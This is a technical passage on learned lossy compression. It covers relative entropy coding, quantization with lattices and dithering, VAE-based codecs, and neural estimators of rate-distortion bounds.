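If the encoder's distribution for an image has a KL divergence of 20 bits from the prior, roughly one in a million draws from the prior lands in the region it occupies, so the list must be about a million draws long to contain a suitable latent. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) cites a theorem that any method that inspects independent draws from the prior one by one needs at least 2^I draws on average. For the image patch this is 2^65,536. Arithmetic coding, by contrast, takes time proportional to the number of bits.

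The problem is worse with a Gaussian latent. In the 1-bit example, a data value s standard deviations from the mean takes 2 · exp(s²/2) draws on average, which is 3.3 at one standard deviation, 180 at three and about 540,000 at five. The probability density of the data falls as exp(−s²/2), which exactly cancels this growth, so the average over all data values is infinite even though the information is 1 bit.

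Splitting the latent into small groups keeps each search short, but every group adds its own overhead. With groups of 16 bits, the image patch needs 4,096 searches of at least 65,536 draws each, and the bound allows up to 35% more bits than the loss counts. According to *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (Wang and Gündüz, 2026), no general algorithm can run in time polynomial in the divergence unless RP = NP. Most complexity theorists think RP and NP are different, in which case a fast method has to exploit the shape of the particular distribution.

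### Faster methods for Gaussian noise

Sending a value x with uniform rather than Gaussian noise takes a few arithmetic operations. The sender and receiver share a random number U, drawn uniformly between −½ and ½. The sender transmits x + U rounded to the nearest whole number, and the receiver subtracts U. The result is distributed exactly as x plus uniform noise of width 1. This method is closely related to the uniform noise that replaces rounding during codec training.

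*Layered quantization*, due to Hegazy and Li, builds Gaussian noise out of uniform noise by also making the rounding step size random. Each coordinate of a point drawn evenly from the surface of the unit sphere in three dimensions is uniform between −1 and 1. Multiplying the point by the length of an independent three-dimensional standard Gaussian vector gives another such vector, so each uniform coordinate becomes a standard normal number.

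Suppose the encoder outputs a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the shared random numbers give a step of 1.6 and U = 0.3. The sender computes 0.87/1.6 + 0.3 = 0.84, rounds this to 1, and transmits it. The receiver computes 1.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.12. Over many seeds, the receiver's values follow the encoder's Gaussian exactly.

The method uses at most 0.52 extra bits per latent, which is the mutual information between the noise and the step size. This overhead is modest for a latent carrying 6 bits, but a VAE can have thousands of latents that each carry a fraction of a bit. The method also needs noise with the same variance for every data item. A linear VAE meets this requirement, but most trained encoders output a different variance for each input.

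*Branch-and-bound* sampling doesn't have this restriction. It works on one latent at a time and repeatedly divides the number line, discarding any part that provably cannot contain the sample to be selected. Flamich and Gündüz report that the running time grows in proportion to the logarithm of the largest density ratio, an exponential improvement. For the data value five standard deviations out, that logarithm is about 19, compared with 540,000 draws. The method still adds the overhead for each latent.

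Several methods handle many latents at once:

- Kobus and colleagues round groups of latents to a grid in a random orientation. This needs fewer bits than treating each latent alone, but the noise is only approximately Gaussian.
- A sender can stop the search after a set number of draws and accept a slightly wrong distribution. Flamich and Gündüz describe a 2025 system that ran such a search on a graphics processor and split one large task into many small steps with a diffusion model. Encoding a medium-sized image took a few seconds instead of hours.
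- Rowan, Phan and Khisti (2026), in *Scalable Discrete-to-Continuous Channel Simulation for Compression and Privacy*, cover inputs with a small number of possible values. The two sides draw one noisy sample for each possible input and shuffle them, and the sender picks one with probabilities chosen to give the exact noise distribution. With codes borrowed from telecommunications, the time for n values grows only as n log n, and they processed blocks of up to 8,192 latents. The exact version is practical up to about 16 input values, so it does not apply directly to a Gaussian VAE, whose encoder means are continuous.

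Wang and Gündüz model the source as a mixture of Gaussians and use relative entropy coding only to send a randomly drawn label that says which Gaussian a value belongs to. Given the label, the value is exactly Gaussian, so ordinary block codes for Gaussian sources can encode it without simulating Gaussian noise. Suppose the mixture has two equally likely Gaussians with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. Sending the more probable label for each value would take 1 bit, while sending a label drawn from its exact probabilities given the value takes 0.49 bits. Wang and Gündüz prove that for any error D below 1, the total rate equals the rate-distortion function, here 0.49 + ½ log₂(1/D) bits.

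### Converting a trained VAE into one with discrete codes

If only rate and distortion matter, a fixed list can replace the random one, as in the proof of the lossy coding theorem. Li and El Gamal use a mixture of two fixed lists to turn their result into an ordinary lossy code, which takes 1 more bit.

*Training-Free Vector Quantization via Gaussian VAEs* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to image models. A *vector-quantized VAE* (VQ-VAE), whose code consists of tokens, is hard to train because choosing the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient. The paper's method, Gaussian Quant, which first appeared in December 2025, trains an ordinary Gaussian VAE. Then, with no further training, it draws K random numbers from the prior as a fixed codebook and replaces each latent with the entry nearest to the encoder's mean.

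The method requires log K to be at least as large as the latent's KL term. Xu and colleagues prove that the chance of missing the mean by more than one encoder standard deviation falls doubly exponentially as log K rises above the KL term and approaches 1 as log K falls below it. When the two are equal, the error can still be large. In the 1-bit example, the chance of missing by more than one standard deviation is 53% with 2 entries, 8% with 8 entries and 0.004% with 32.

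Since every latent shares the codebook, all latents should have about the same KL term. In an ordinary VAE the KL terms differ, as they should under reverse water-filling. In a VAE averaging 4 bits per latent, individual latents ranged from 0.26 to 27.3 bits. Xu and colleagues therefore give each latent its own weight on the KL term during training, raising the weight when its KL term exceeds the target and lowering it when the term falls short. This narrowed the range to 2.9–5.6 bits.

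They measured quality by the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which expresses squared error in decibels. With a 16-entry codebook, conversion of the ordinary VAE reduced PSNR from 32.7 to 26.4 dB, while the constrained VAE went only from 32.6 to 32.1 dB. The constraint can be looser if one token covers a group of latents, because then only the group's total has to match. With groups of 4 to 16 latents and 65,536 entries, the PSNR on ImageNet for one of the two architectures was:

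| Bits per pixel | Ordinary VAE | Constrained VAE | Converted | Best trained VQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28.60 | 28.05 | 27.61 | 26.51 |
| 0.5 | 31.18 | 30.84 | 30.17 | 29.29 |
| 1 | 32.73 | 32.75 | 32.47 | 32.38 |

The rates for the two VAEs are KL terms, and those for the last two columns are actual token bits. At 0.25 bits per pixel, encoding the latents in actual bits lowers PSNR by about 1 dB, and roughly half of that drop comes from the equal allocation. At 1 bit per pixel the drop is small, but so is the advantage over VQ-VAEs trained directly. The training loss also included perceptual and adversarial terms, so PSNR measures only part of what the networks were trained to optimise.

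Choosing the nearest codebook entry, as Gaussian Quant does, worked as well as drawing a random sample. Gaussian Quant scored 32.11 dB, and three relative entropy coding methods applied to the same VAE all scored 32.09 dB. Matching the codebook size to the KL term mattered less than the theory suggests. A VAE trained for 14 bits per token reached 27.79 dB with an 18-bit codebook, almost the same as the 27.86 dB of a VAE trained for 18 bits. The nearest entry in a large codebook can be closer to the encoder's mean than a random sample would be, which removes noise that the decoder was trained to handle.

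## Codecs that round the latent code, and their distance from the limit

Relative entropy coding sends a latent with its noise intact, but the search for a suitable sample is slow. Most learned codecs leave out the noise, round each latent to the nearest whole number, and compress the results with an arithmetic coder, which is fast. At high rates, rounding uses about a quarter of a bit more per latent than Shannon's limit.

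### Transform, round, encode

Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli (2016), in *End-to-end Optimized Image Compression*, describe a codec that works in four steps:

1. An encoder network, the *analysis transform*, turns the image into a list of latents.
2. The codec rounds each latent to the nearest whole number.
3. An *entropy model* assigns a probability P to every whole number, and an arithmetic coder spends about −log₂ P bits on each one.
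4. The receiver recovers the whole numbers exactly, and a decoder network, the *synthesis transform*, turns them into an image.

Suppose the entropy model treats a latent as Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A latent of 1.3 rounds to 1. The probability that a latent falls between 0.5 and 1.5, and so rounds to 1, is 0.175 under this model, so the rounded value takes about 2.5 bits to encode.

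JPEG follows the same plan with a fixed linear transform on small blocks of pixels, and its designers tuned the transform, the rounding and the entropy code separately. Ballé and his co-authors trained all the parts together to minimize R + λD, where λ is the weight on distortion that earlier sections call κ. A rounding step of 1 is enough for every rate because the networks can scale the latents. They trained one model per value of λ on 6,507 photographs. On other images, the models generally had better rate-distortion performance than JPEG and JPEG 2000, with rate measured by actual file size.

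Their entropy model treated the latents as independent. Later codecs add a *hyperprior*, a small second code from which the receiver computes a separate variance for each latent, so a patch of smooth sky takes almost no bits. Many also have a *context model*, which predicts each latent from those already decoded.

### Uniform noise in place of rounding

Gradient descent cannot train through rounding because the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. A latent of 1.3, for example, still rounds to 1 after a tiny change. During training, Ballé and his co-authors replaced rounding with uniform noise of width 1 added to each latent, so a latent of 1.3 can become anything between 0.8 and 1.8.

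The rate barely needs to change. Adding the noise smooths the density of the latent. The smoothed density at a whole number n is the average of the original density from n − ½ to n + ½, which equals the probability of rounding to n. In the example, the smoothed density at 1 is 0.175. Between whole numbers, it interpolates between the neighbouring probabilities, which gives the smooth function that training needs.

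The result is the loss of a VAE with a uniform encoder. The KL term again reduces to the average of −log p(z), and the prior is the smoothed density, which the model learns. The decoder is Gaussian, with variance 1/(2λ) if the rate is in nats, so the water level θ is also 1/(2λ).

Training and use differ in three ways:

- A learned decoder variance can shrink towards zero, which sends λ towards infinity and the model towards lossless coding. A codec needs a good model at every λ.
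- The VAE's rate is an information quantity for continuous latents, whereas a codec produces a file. Ballé and his co-authors warn that comparing the two can mislead.
- The noise is a poor stand-in for rounding when a latent varies little. A Gaussian latent with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost always rounds to 0 and costs practically nothing, but with uniform noise its rate is 0.26 bits.

An alternative to training with noise is the *straight-through estimator*, which rounds as usual but computes gradients as if rounding had changed nothing. *Nonlinear Transform Coding* (Ballé, Chou and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on a Laplace source. Training with noise and then rounding matched the best possible scalar quantizer, while straight-through training was unstable at low rates. Lei and colleagues also found straight-through training less stable on Gaussian data, but it gave better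 results than training with noise at low rates, probably because the noise blurs the density too much there.

### Dithered quantization

A codec can also keep the uniform noise when it is in use, but it then needs the shared random offset from the previous section. This method is called *dithered quantization*, and Jacob Ziv studied it in 1985 under the name universal quantization. Let u be the offset, y the latent and c the whole number the sender transmits. The receiver then has c + u.

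The dithered codec's rate equals the training rate exactly. Given u, the sender transmits c when y lies within ½ of c + u, which happens with probability equal to the smoothed density at c + u. Since c + u has the same distribution as z, which is y plus uniform noise, the average code length equals the average of −log p(z) in the training loss.

The error is also independent of the data, which ordinary rounding cannot guarantee. But *On Constrained Randomized Quantization* (2012) notes that the method compresses worse than the best quantizer, especially at low rates. In the comparison on the Laplace source, random offsets were slightly worse than a fixed one at low rates. This is because a random offset often places a rounding threshold in the middle of a narrow distribution, such as that of the latent with a standard deviation of 0.1. Most codecs round without an offset despite the mismatch.

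### A quarter of a bit per dimension

To see what rounding costs at high rates, take a latent Y with a smooth density and a small rounding step Δ. Within one step the density is nearly flat, so the error is uniform with variance D = Δ²/12. The probability of a cell is about the density times Δ, so the entropy of the rounded value is

H ≈ h(Y) − log Δ = h(Y) − ½ log(12D).

The Shannon lower bound is h(Y) − ½ log(2πeD), which R(D) approaches as D shrinks. In the difference, h(Y) and D both cancel:

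½ log₂(2πe/12) ≈ 0.255 bits.

This is the *space-filling loss*, which amounts to 1.53 dB more error at equal rate. It is the same for every source with a smooth density, and it equals the amount by which the entropy of Gaussian noise exceeds that of uniform noise with the same variance.

At low rates, the excess over the limit is smaller in bits but can be a larger share of the total rate. Rounding a standard normal value with a step of 2, and reconstructing it at the mean of its cell, takes 1.24 bits for a mean squared error of 0.254, which is 0.25 bits above the limit. With a step of 4, it takes 0.31 bits for an error of 0.744, which is 0.10 bits above the limit of 0.21.

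The loss comes from the cubic cells that rounding produces, whose corners are far from the centre. A *lattice*, a regular arrangement of points, can have rounder cells. Its quality depends on the *normalized second moment* G, the mean squared error per dimension for points spread evenly over a cell of volume 1. The derivation above then gives a loss of ½ log₂(2πeG). For the best-known lattices in several dimensions, the values are:

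| Lattice | Dimensions | G | Loss (bits per dimension) | Loss (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | any | 0.0833 | 0.255 | 1.53 |
| Hexagonal | 2 | 0.0802 | 0.227 | 1.37 |
| D₄∗ | 4 | 0.0766 | 0.194 | 1.17 |
| E₈ | 8 | 0.0717 | 0.146 | 0.88 |
| Leech | 24 | 0.0658 | 0.084 | 0.51 |

The loss can approach zero as the dimension grows, because the cells of good lattices become nearly spherical. But finding the nearest lattice point is NP-hard in general, and only certain lattices, including those in the table, have fast methods for it. *Optimal Neural Compressors for the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2025) points to recent *polar lattices*, which reach the spherical limit and can be searched in polynomial time.

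### Can the networks reshape the cells?

Because the encoder and decoder are nonlinear, a codec that rounds in the latent space might still have rounder cells in the data space. Nonlinear transforms do adapt the cells to the data. Ballé, Chou and their co-authors trained codecs on a banana-shaped distribution in the plane. The linear transform could only produce a regular grid, while the nonlinear one bent its cells along the curve and came very close to the best vector quantizer. The remaining difference was tiny, but in two dimensions rounder cells can save only 0.028 bits per dimension at high rates.

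In theory, a codec cannot reshape the cells this way at high rates. Tamás Linder, Ram Zamir and Kenneth Zeger showed in 1999 that when a codec warps the data, quantizes it with a lattice and undoes the warp, even the best warp leaves a loss that depends only on the lattice. Intuitively, a smooth map is almost linear over a small cell, and a linear map can turn a square into a parallelogram but not into a hexagon.

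Lei and colleagues studied the same question at ordinary rates. Their source was a block of n independent standard normal values, which has no structure for the networks to learn. The learned codec matched the best entropy-coded scalar quantizer at n = 1 and did no better than scalar quantization at n = 2. Its cells at n = 2 were squares, perhaps rotated, while the optimal quantizer's cells are hexagons. Lei and colleagues also varied the networks' depth, width, nonlinearities and biases, gave the latent more dimensions than the data, and tried larger n, but no model beat scalar quantization.

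### Lattice transform coding

Their remedy, *lattice transform coding*, replaces rounding with a search for the nearest lattice point and leaves the rest of the design alone. Two parts of the training need changes:

- **Probability of a cell.** For whole numbers the entropy model can compute this exactly. For other lattices, the method scales the lattice so that each cell has volume 1, draws 4,096 random points in the cell and averages the model's density over them.
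- **Gradients.** The error term uses the straight-through estimator, and the rate term uses either that or uniform noise over a lattice cell.

For independent Gaussian values, the hexagonal, D₄∗ and E₈ lattices came very close to the optimal vector quantizer in 2, 4 and 8 dimensions. Finding the optimal quantizer in 24 dimensions required too much computation, but the Leech lattice narrowed the gap to R(D) further. The saving in rate at a given error was roughly constant, as expected from the high-rate formula, and similar gains appeared on two non-Gaussian sources.

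In 8 dimensions, two lattices that are not the best for that dimension did only about as well as the optimal quantizer in 4 dimensions. An entropy model that treated the latents as independent led to nearly optimal cells but overestimated the probability-based code length, so a codec could have good cells and still produce files that are too large. A flow model nearly removed the excess code length.

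Lei and colleagues also tested structured data. On speech, with 33 values per item, D₄∗ and E₈ beat rounding at rates above about 7 bits per item. On a physics dataset with 16 values per item, the hexagonal lattice was best at low rates and D₄∗ was best at high rates.

Lei and colleagues also used lattices to code many data items as one block, encoding each item separately and then applying a lattice across the corresponding latents of different items. One test source was the *sawbridge*, a signal of 1,024 samples that rises steadily except for one sudden drop at a random time. The time of the drop determines the whole signal, and a rounding codec is already the best one-shot code for this source. Coding blocks of signals together still brought the rate down towards R(D), as it did on the banana source.

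### Shallow autoencoders with one-bit latents

The experiments on Gaussian data show that trained networks failed to beat scalar quantization, but they cannot prove that no training run would succeed. For a much simpler network, there is a proof. Shevchenko, Kögler and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods*, analysed an autoencoder that computes

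x̂ = A · sign(Bx),

where x has d independent standard normal values and B has n rows. The code consists of n signs, so the rate is r = n/d bits per value.

For r up to 1, the least possible error per value is 1 − (2/π)r. The best encoder sends the sign of the data along each of n perpendicular directions, and the decoder reconstructs ±√(2/π) along those directions and zero along the rest. This is the one-bit scalar quantizer from earlier, applied to a fraction r of the values after a rotation. Shevchenko and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches this optimum when r is below 1 and d is large.

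For r above 1, the least error approaches 0.571/(r + 0.571) in high dimensions. The Gaussian limit is 2^(−2r):

| Bits per value | Shallow autoencoder | Gaussian limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.682 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0039 |

Beyond 1 bit the gap widens quickly, because the extra signs come from overlapping directions and a linear decoder mostly just averages them. At 2 bits, even a plain four-level quantizer applied to each value does better, with an error of 0.118. For r up to 1, a better decoder would not help if the encoder is a random rotation followed by signs, so beating 0.363 at 1 bit requires a different kind of encoder.

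When the variances differ, the signs go first to the directions of largest variance, much as bits do in reverse water-filling. Shevchenko and colleagues also trained the network on small greyscale photographs, and the errors agreed well with the Gaussian formulas.

That agreement can mean that a network is ignoring structure in the data. In *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024) studied *sparse* data, in which each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise Gaussian with variance 1/p. They proved that, for rates below 1 bit, gradient descent on the same network reaches the same error on sparse data as on ordinary Gaussian data, whatever p is. This happens because each sign depends on a mixture of many inputs, and such a mixture is approximately Gaussian.

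The waste can be large. With p = 0.1, a code for long blocks could use 0.47 of its 1 bit per value for the positions of the nonzero values and the rest for their sizes. Its error would be about 0.0006, compared with 0.363. Kögler and colleagues proved that applying a suitable nonlinear function to each output of the decoder lowers the error, and that a deeper decoder can lower it further.

For some sources, changing only the encoder reduces the error. If the average absolute value of the data is above √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, sending the signs of the raw values gives a lower error than rotating first. The extreme case is the coin with values +1 and −1, which has an average absolute value of 1 and no error.

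### What explains the gap for images

Three explanations compete for the distance between learned image codecs and Shannon's limit, and they make different predictions.

If the cause is cell shape, better lattices should help by a predictable amount. In a codec with 0.75 latents per pixel, rounding would waste 0.19 bits per pixel if every latent carried several bits. At 0.5 bits per pixel, the average latent carries only 0.67 bits, so the waste should be smaller. Rounding to the Leech lattice instead of to whole numbers can save at most about 1 dB at high rates, so any larger gain must come from something else.

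If one-shot coding causes the gap, compressing many images together should help. The bound given earlier allows almost no gain from this for an image patch, but a large one for a speech item of a few bits. Lei and colleagues conclude that for images most of the gap must come from the codec itself.

If imperfect transforms and entropy models cause the gap, better networks should narrow it without any change to the rounding. This fits the history of the field, in which hyperpriors and context models brought large gains without replacing the rounding. There is no formula for the size of the remaining gap.

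Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Rate-Distortion Limits in Learned Image Compression*, tried to separate the causes of the gap between learned codecs and the rate-distortion limit. They started from a hyperprior codec and replaced its estimated variances with ideal ones, its rounding with a simulated Gaussian test channel, or both. On a standard set of test photographs, each change improved the computed rate-distortion curve, and context modelling improved it further.

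However, the computed curve is not a valid limit. Wang and colleagues use the square of each latent as its variance, which a receiver could know only after decoding the latent. For a plain Gaussian source at small D, their formula ½ log₂(y²/D) gives an average rate 0.92 bits below R(D), which no codec can achieve. The measured benefit of "ideal" variances therefore includes information whose bits are not counted in the rate, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each cause contributes.

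### Lattices and codebooks in current codecs

According to *Differentiable Vector Quantization for Rate-Distortion Optimization of Generative Image Compression* (2026), most learned image codecs still round each latent separately, while *vector quantization*, which replaces a group of latents with an entry from a learned codebook, is used mainly at very low bitrates. One obstacle is that the encoder gets no gradient from the rate when it chooses an entry. The paper's method still sends the nearest entry but estimates the rate from a softened choice among entries, which lets gradients reach the encoder.

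Lattices offer a compromise, since they need no stored list of entries. Some image codecs use a fixed lattice and others learn its shape during training, according to *Improving 3D Gaussian Splatting Compression by Scene-Adaptive Lattice Vector Quantization* (2025). The video codec *Uni-LVC* (2026) learns the lattice and also uses it to change the bitrate, by multiplying the latents by a factor before quantizing and dividing by the same factor afterwards. At high rates, doubling the factor adds 1 bit per latent and cuts the error in the latents to a quarter.

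A learned lattice can fill space better than rounding and also exploit correlations between latents, so the codec's gain over rounding does not measure the benefit of cell shape alone.

The case for vector quantization is stronger in image tokenizers, whose codes have a fixed length. In *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) compare it with scalar quantization and with *product quantization*, which splits each vector into parts and gives each part its own codebook. Scalar quantization is a special case of product quantization, which is itself a special case of vector quantization. With the same latents and the same number of entries, the best vector codebook therefore cannot have a larger error than the other two.

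Earlier experiments often found the opposite, because training left much of a large vector codebook unused. Comparisons between separately trained systems also confuse the effect of the quantizer with that of the latents' scale, since doubling the latents quadruples the squared error. After matching both the latents and the rate, Fang and colleagues found that recent vector quantizers had the lowest error and, once the decoder had adapted, the best reconstructions.

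These gains do not carry over directly to codecs with entropy coding. At high rates, the best fixed-length scalar code for Gaussian values has an error 4.35 dB above Shannon's limit, compared with 1.53 dB for rounding with an entropy code, so vector quantization can reduce the error much more in a tokenizer.

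## Estimating the limit for real data

Nobody can write down the probability density of photographs or speech, so the exact Shannon limit needed to judge a codec is unknown. Researchers instead use samples to compute upper and lower bounds on R(D). The upper bound is much easier to compute because any noisy map from data to reconstruction gives a point on or above the curve, so one good map is enough, whereas a lower bound must hold for every possible map.

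### An upper bound from a trained VAE

The rate and squared error of any VAE lie on or above R(D), so Yang and Mandt estimate R(D) by training VAEs. Training with different values of κ, the weight on squared error in the loss, traces an upper bound on R(D), which better networks can lower. To keep the prior mismatch small, they used a flow as the prior for small data items and, for images, a hierarchy of latents in which each layer's prior depends on the layers above it.

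One test of the method used a Gaussian with 1,000 independent components, with variances drawn at random between 0 and 2. The bound matched the exact reverse water-filling curve, with or without a decoder, as long as the latent had at least 1,000 dimensions. With fewer dimensions the bound was loose, as the linear theory predicts when a component whose variance is above the water level has no latent dimension. Deeper nonlinear networks took longer to train and often gave a worse bound.

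This test favours the method, because the best map for a Gaussian source is linear with Gaussian noise, which the networks can express exactly. For other data, we cannot tell from the upper bound alone how far it lies above R(D).

### A lower bound from the dual problem

For a given κ, let F be the smallest possible value of Shannon's sum, I(X;X̂) + κ · E[d(X,X̂)]. Then R(D) is at least F − κD for every D, which is a straight line that touches the curve from below. But F is a minimum, so trying out particular maps can only overestimate it. A lower bound needs F written as a maximum. Yang and Mandt use a version that extends a result of Shannon's from 1959:

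F = max E[−ln g(X)], over positive functions g with E[exp(−κ d(X,y))/g(X)] ≤ 1 for every reconstruction y.

To see that no allowed g gives too large a value, take any map p(y|x) and let q(y) be the overall distribution of its reconstructions. Its sum exceeds E[−ln g(X)] by

E[−ln(q(y) exp(−κ d(x,y)) / (p(y|x) g(x)))].

By Jensen's inequality, the average of −ln of the ratio is at least −ln of the ratio's average. Averaging the ratio cancels p(y|x) and leaves the left side of the constraint, averaged over q. This is at most 1, so its −ln is at least 0 and the excess is never negative.

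For a single standard normal value with water level θ = 1/(2κ) below 1, the best function is g(x) = √θ exp(−x²/2). The constraint holds with equality for every y, and F = ½ ln(1/θ) + ½. At θ = 0.25, F is 1.19 nats, and the line 1.19 − 2D gives the correct rate of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, at D = 0.25.

Yang and Mandt train a neural network u and set g = c · u, where c is the largest value over all y of E[exp(−κ d(X,y))/u(X)]. Finding c requires a global search over reconstructions y. The source is also unknown, so they replace the expectation with an average over k samples. Under squared error, this average is a sum of k Gaussian bumps centred on the samples, and they search for its maximum by hill climbing from each centre. The maximum tends to exceed c because the search picks the y that best suits those particular samples. This loosens the bound but keeps it valid on average, and the excess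 shrinks as k grows.

### Why the lower bound needs so many samples

This method can never give a bound on F above ln k. One candidate for y is a sample itself, whose error against itself is zero. That sample alone contributes 1/(k · u) to the average, so the estimate of c is on average at least E[1/u]/k. The bound on F, which is E[−ln u] − ln c, is then at most

ln k + E[ln(1/u)] − ln E[1/u],

and by Jensen's inequality the last two terms together are never positive.

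A tight bound therefore requires ln k to be at least F = R + κD. For n standard normal values, κD is n/2 nats. Twenty values at 1 bit each have a rate of 13.9 nats and an F of 23.9 nats, so k must exceed 20 billion. In Yang and Mandt's experiments with k = 1,024, the lower bound loosened quickly as the dimension grew and was already poor at 16 dimensions. At 20 dimensions, doubling k raised the bound on F by only about ln 2.

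This obstacle applies to any algorithm. Suppose an artificial source picks uniformly at random from k² items drawn from the true source. Its R(D) is at most ln k², or 2 ln k. About 61% of the time, k draws from the artificial source contain no repeats, and they then look exactly like k draws from the true source. A method whose lower bounds are reliable for every source can therefore rarely certify more than 2 ln k nats. Certifying 1 bit per pixel for a 256 × 256 image patch would take at least 2^32,768 samples. Assumptions about the source can avoid the problem. For example, earlier lower bounds for speech and video assumed Gaussian models, but such bounds are only as reliable as the assumption.

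### Data with few intrinsic dimensions

The lower bound works much better when the data vary in only a few ways. Yang and Mandt embedded the two-dimensional banana-shaped distribution in spaces of up to 1,000 dimensions, and the upper and lower bounds stayed close together with k fixed at 2,048.

They also generated 128 × 128 images of dogs with a pretrained GAN, setting all but two or four of its 128 random inputs to zero, so each image has 49,152 values but only two or four intrinsic dimensions. With four, the bounds put R(D) between about 4 and 8 nats per image at a mean squared error of 0.001. The rate of a learned codec trained on these images stayed roughly within a factor of two of this range. JPEG's rate was orders of magnitude higher and did not change with the number of active inputs.

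The bounds were also closer on measured data than on Gaussians of similar dimension. For particle decays described by 16 numbers each, a learned codec used an average of 0.5 nats per item more than the upper bound. The gap between the bounds was wider for speech features with 33 values. When Yang and Mandt kept only two coordinates so that Blahut–Arimoto could run on a fine grid, its result nearly matched the upper bound on both datasets.

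### Estimators without an encoder

Two later methods also compute upper bounds but do not train an encoder. They use the exact Blahut–Arimoto map and search only for the distribution of reconstructions y that minimises the average of −ln Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(−κ d(x,y)) over y.

*Neural Estimation of the Rate-Distortion Function With Applications to Operational Source Coding* (Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2022) introduces NERD, an estimator that trains a generator network, as in a GAN, to turn random noise into reconstructions. The user sets D, and NERD solves for κ at every training step. On a Gaussian with 20 correlated values, it matched the exact curve below 10 bits and became unstable above that. It works with any differentiable error measure, whereas Yang and Mandt's lower bound is practical only for squared error.

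The Wasserstein gradient method of Yang and colleagues uses no neural network. It places n points in the data space and moves each towards an average of the data, in which each data value is weighted by the probability that the best map sends it to that point. For a coin with values +1 and −1 and κ = 1, two points that start at ±0.2 move apart and settle at ±0.96, which gives a rate of 0.85 bits and a squared error of 0.083. Blahut–Arimoto would leave the points at ±0.2 and adjust only their probabilities.

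In a harder test, the data were points on a circle with Gaussian noise added, so the best reconstructions were known to lie evenly on the circle. The Wasserstein method's twenty moving points spread out around it. Blahut–Arimoto could not move its starting points, and the neural methods had difficulty placing their reconstructions exactly on the circle. The Wasserstein method also gave the tightest upper bounds on the particle, speech and MNIST data at rates within its range, and on MNIST it converged at least ten times faster than the neural methods.

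NERD and the Wasserstein method both fail at high rates because they compare each data item with reconstructions chosen independently of it, and only about one in e^R of those is close enough to matter. With M reconstructions, the estimated rate cannot exceed ln M, since the map only selects one of M points. Lei and colleagues used 40,000 for small images, which allows at most 10.6 nats (15.3 bits). A rate of 26 nats, as in the MNIST VAEs described earlier, would require about 200 billion. A VAE avoids this limit because its encoder uses the data item to choose where in the latent space to sample.

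The 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues adds a family of methods based on *neural mutual-information estimation*. One network generates reconstructions from the data, and a second network, the critic T, estimates their mutual information by maximising

E[T(X,X̂)] − ln E[exp(T(X,X̂′))],

where X̂′ is a reconstruction of some other data item. With a perfect critic this equals the mutual information, and with any other it is too low. The rate of an imperfect map is too high, so the two errors pull in opposite directions and the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

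On a five-dimensional Gaussian, all three families reproduced the exact curve at low rates. At high rates, NERD and the critic method deviated from it, while the VAE stayed accurate, as expected, because it can express the optimal map for this source. On MNIST, in a related problem of keeping only the information about the digit's label, the variational method was the least accurate of the three, and a relative of NERD came closest to the theoretical curve.

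| Method | What training adjusts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Encoder, decoder and prior | Upper bound | Loose if the networks cannot express a good map |
| NERD | Generator of reconstructions | Upper bound | Rates above ln M |
| Wasserstein method | Positions of n points | Upper bound | Rates above ln n |
| Critic method | Noisy map and critic | Estimate only | Unstable training, high rates |
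| Dual method | Function g | Lower bound | Values of R + κD above ln k |

### The trap of finite datasets

Since log₂ n bits are enough to identify any one of n samples, an estimator that treats the samples as the source will produce a curve that reaches zero error at that rate, whatever the true source is.

Lei and colleagues showed this by running Blahut–Arimoto on 60,000 MNIST images, with the images themselves as the possible reconstructions. The curve wrongly reached zero error at 15.87 bits, which is log₂ 60,000. Its error at a rate of zero was also far too high, because the best reconstruction there is the mean image, which was not among the possible reconstructions. NERD can generate the mean image, and its curve ended at the correct error.

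The remedy is to fix the trained model and then average its rate and error over new samples. Yang and Mandt set aside 10,000 of the 331,699 particle decays for this purpose. Curves measured on a training set need more care. When the MNIST training set is itself the source, R(D) never exceeds 15.87 bits, so any upper bound above that rate is loose for that source, though it may be reasonable for the wider population of handwritten digits.

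### Gaussian mixtures

Gaussian mixtures offer a different route, because their R(D) is known to within a few bits even in high dimensions. Each data item comes from one of K Gaussians, and a hidden label T records which one. If the sender and receiver both knew the label for free, reverse water-filling would give the rate, written R_cond(D) here. Wang and Gündüz start from the inequalities

R_cond(D) ≤ R(D) ≤ R_cond(D) + I(X;T).

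The bounds differ by at most log₂ K bits per item, however many dimensions the item has.

*PrismQuant* (Park, Park et al., 2026) proves that R_cond(D) uses a single water level for all the Gaussians. Each Gaussian's probability multiplies both its rate and its error, so it cancels when one sets the derivative to zero. For two equally likely Gaussians with variances 4 and 0.25 and an average error of 0.5, the common level is 0.75. Each value from the wide Gaussian gets 1.21 bits, and values from the narrow one get none. Some earlier codecs gave each Gaussian its own level, which generally wastes bits.

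The PrismQuant codec sends the label of the most probable Gaussian without loss, rotates the item onto that Gaussian's eigenvectors, and quantizes each component. With 16 Gaussians and 256 values per item, the label takes at most 4 bits, or 0.016 bits per value. Because the codec quantizes components one at a time, the space-filling loss should also add a quarter of a bit per active component at high rates. On synthetic mixtures, the codec came close to the theoretical bound. On wireless channel data, it was competitive with neural codecs whose models were more than ten times larger.

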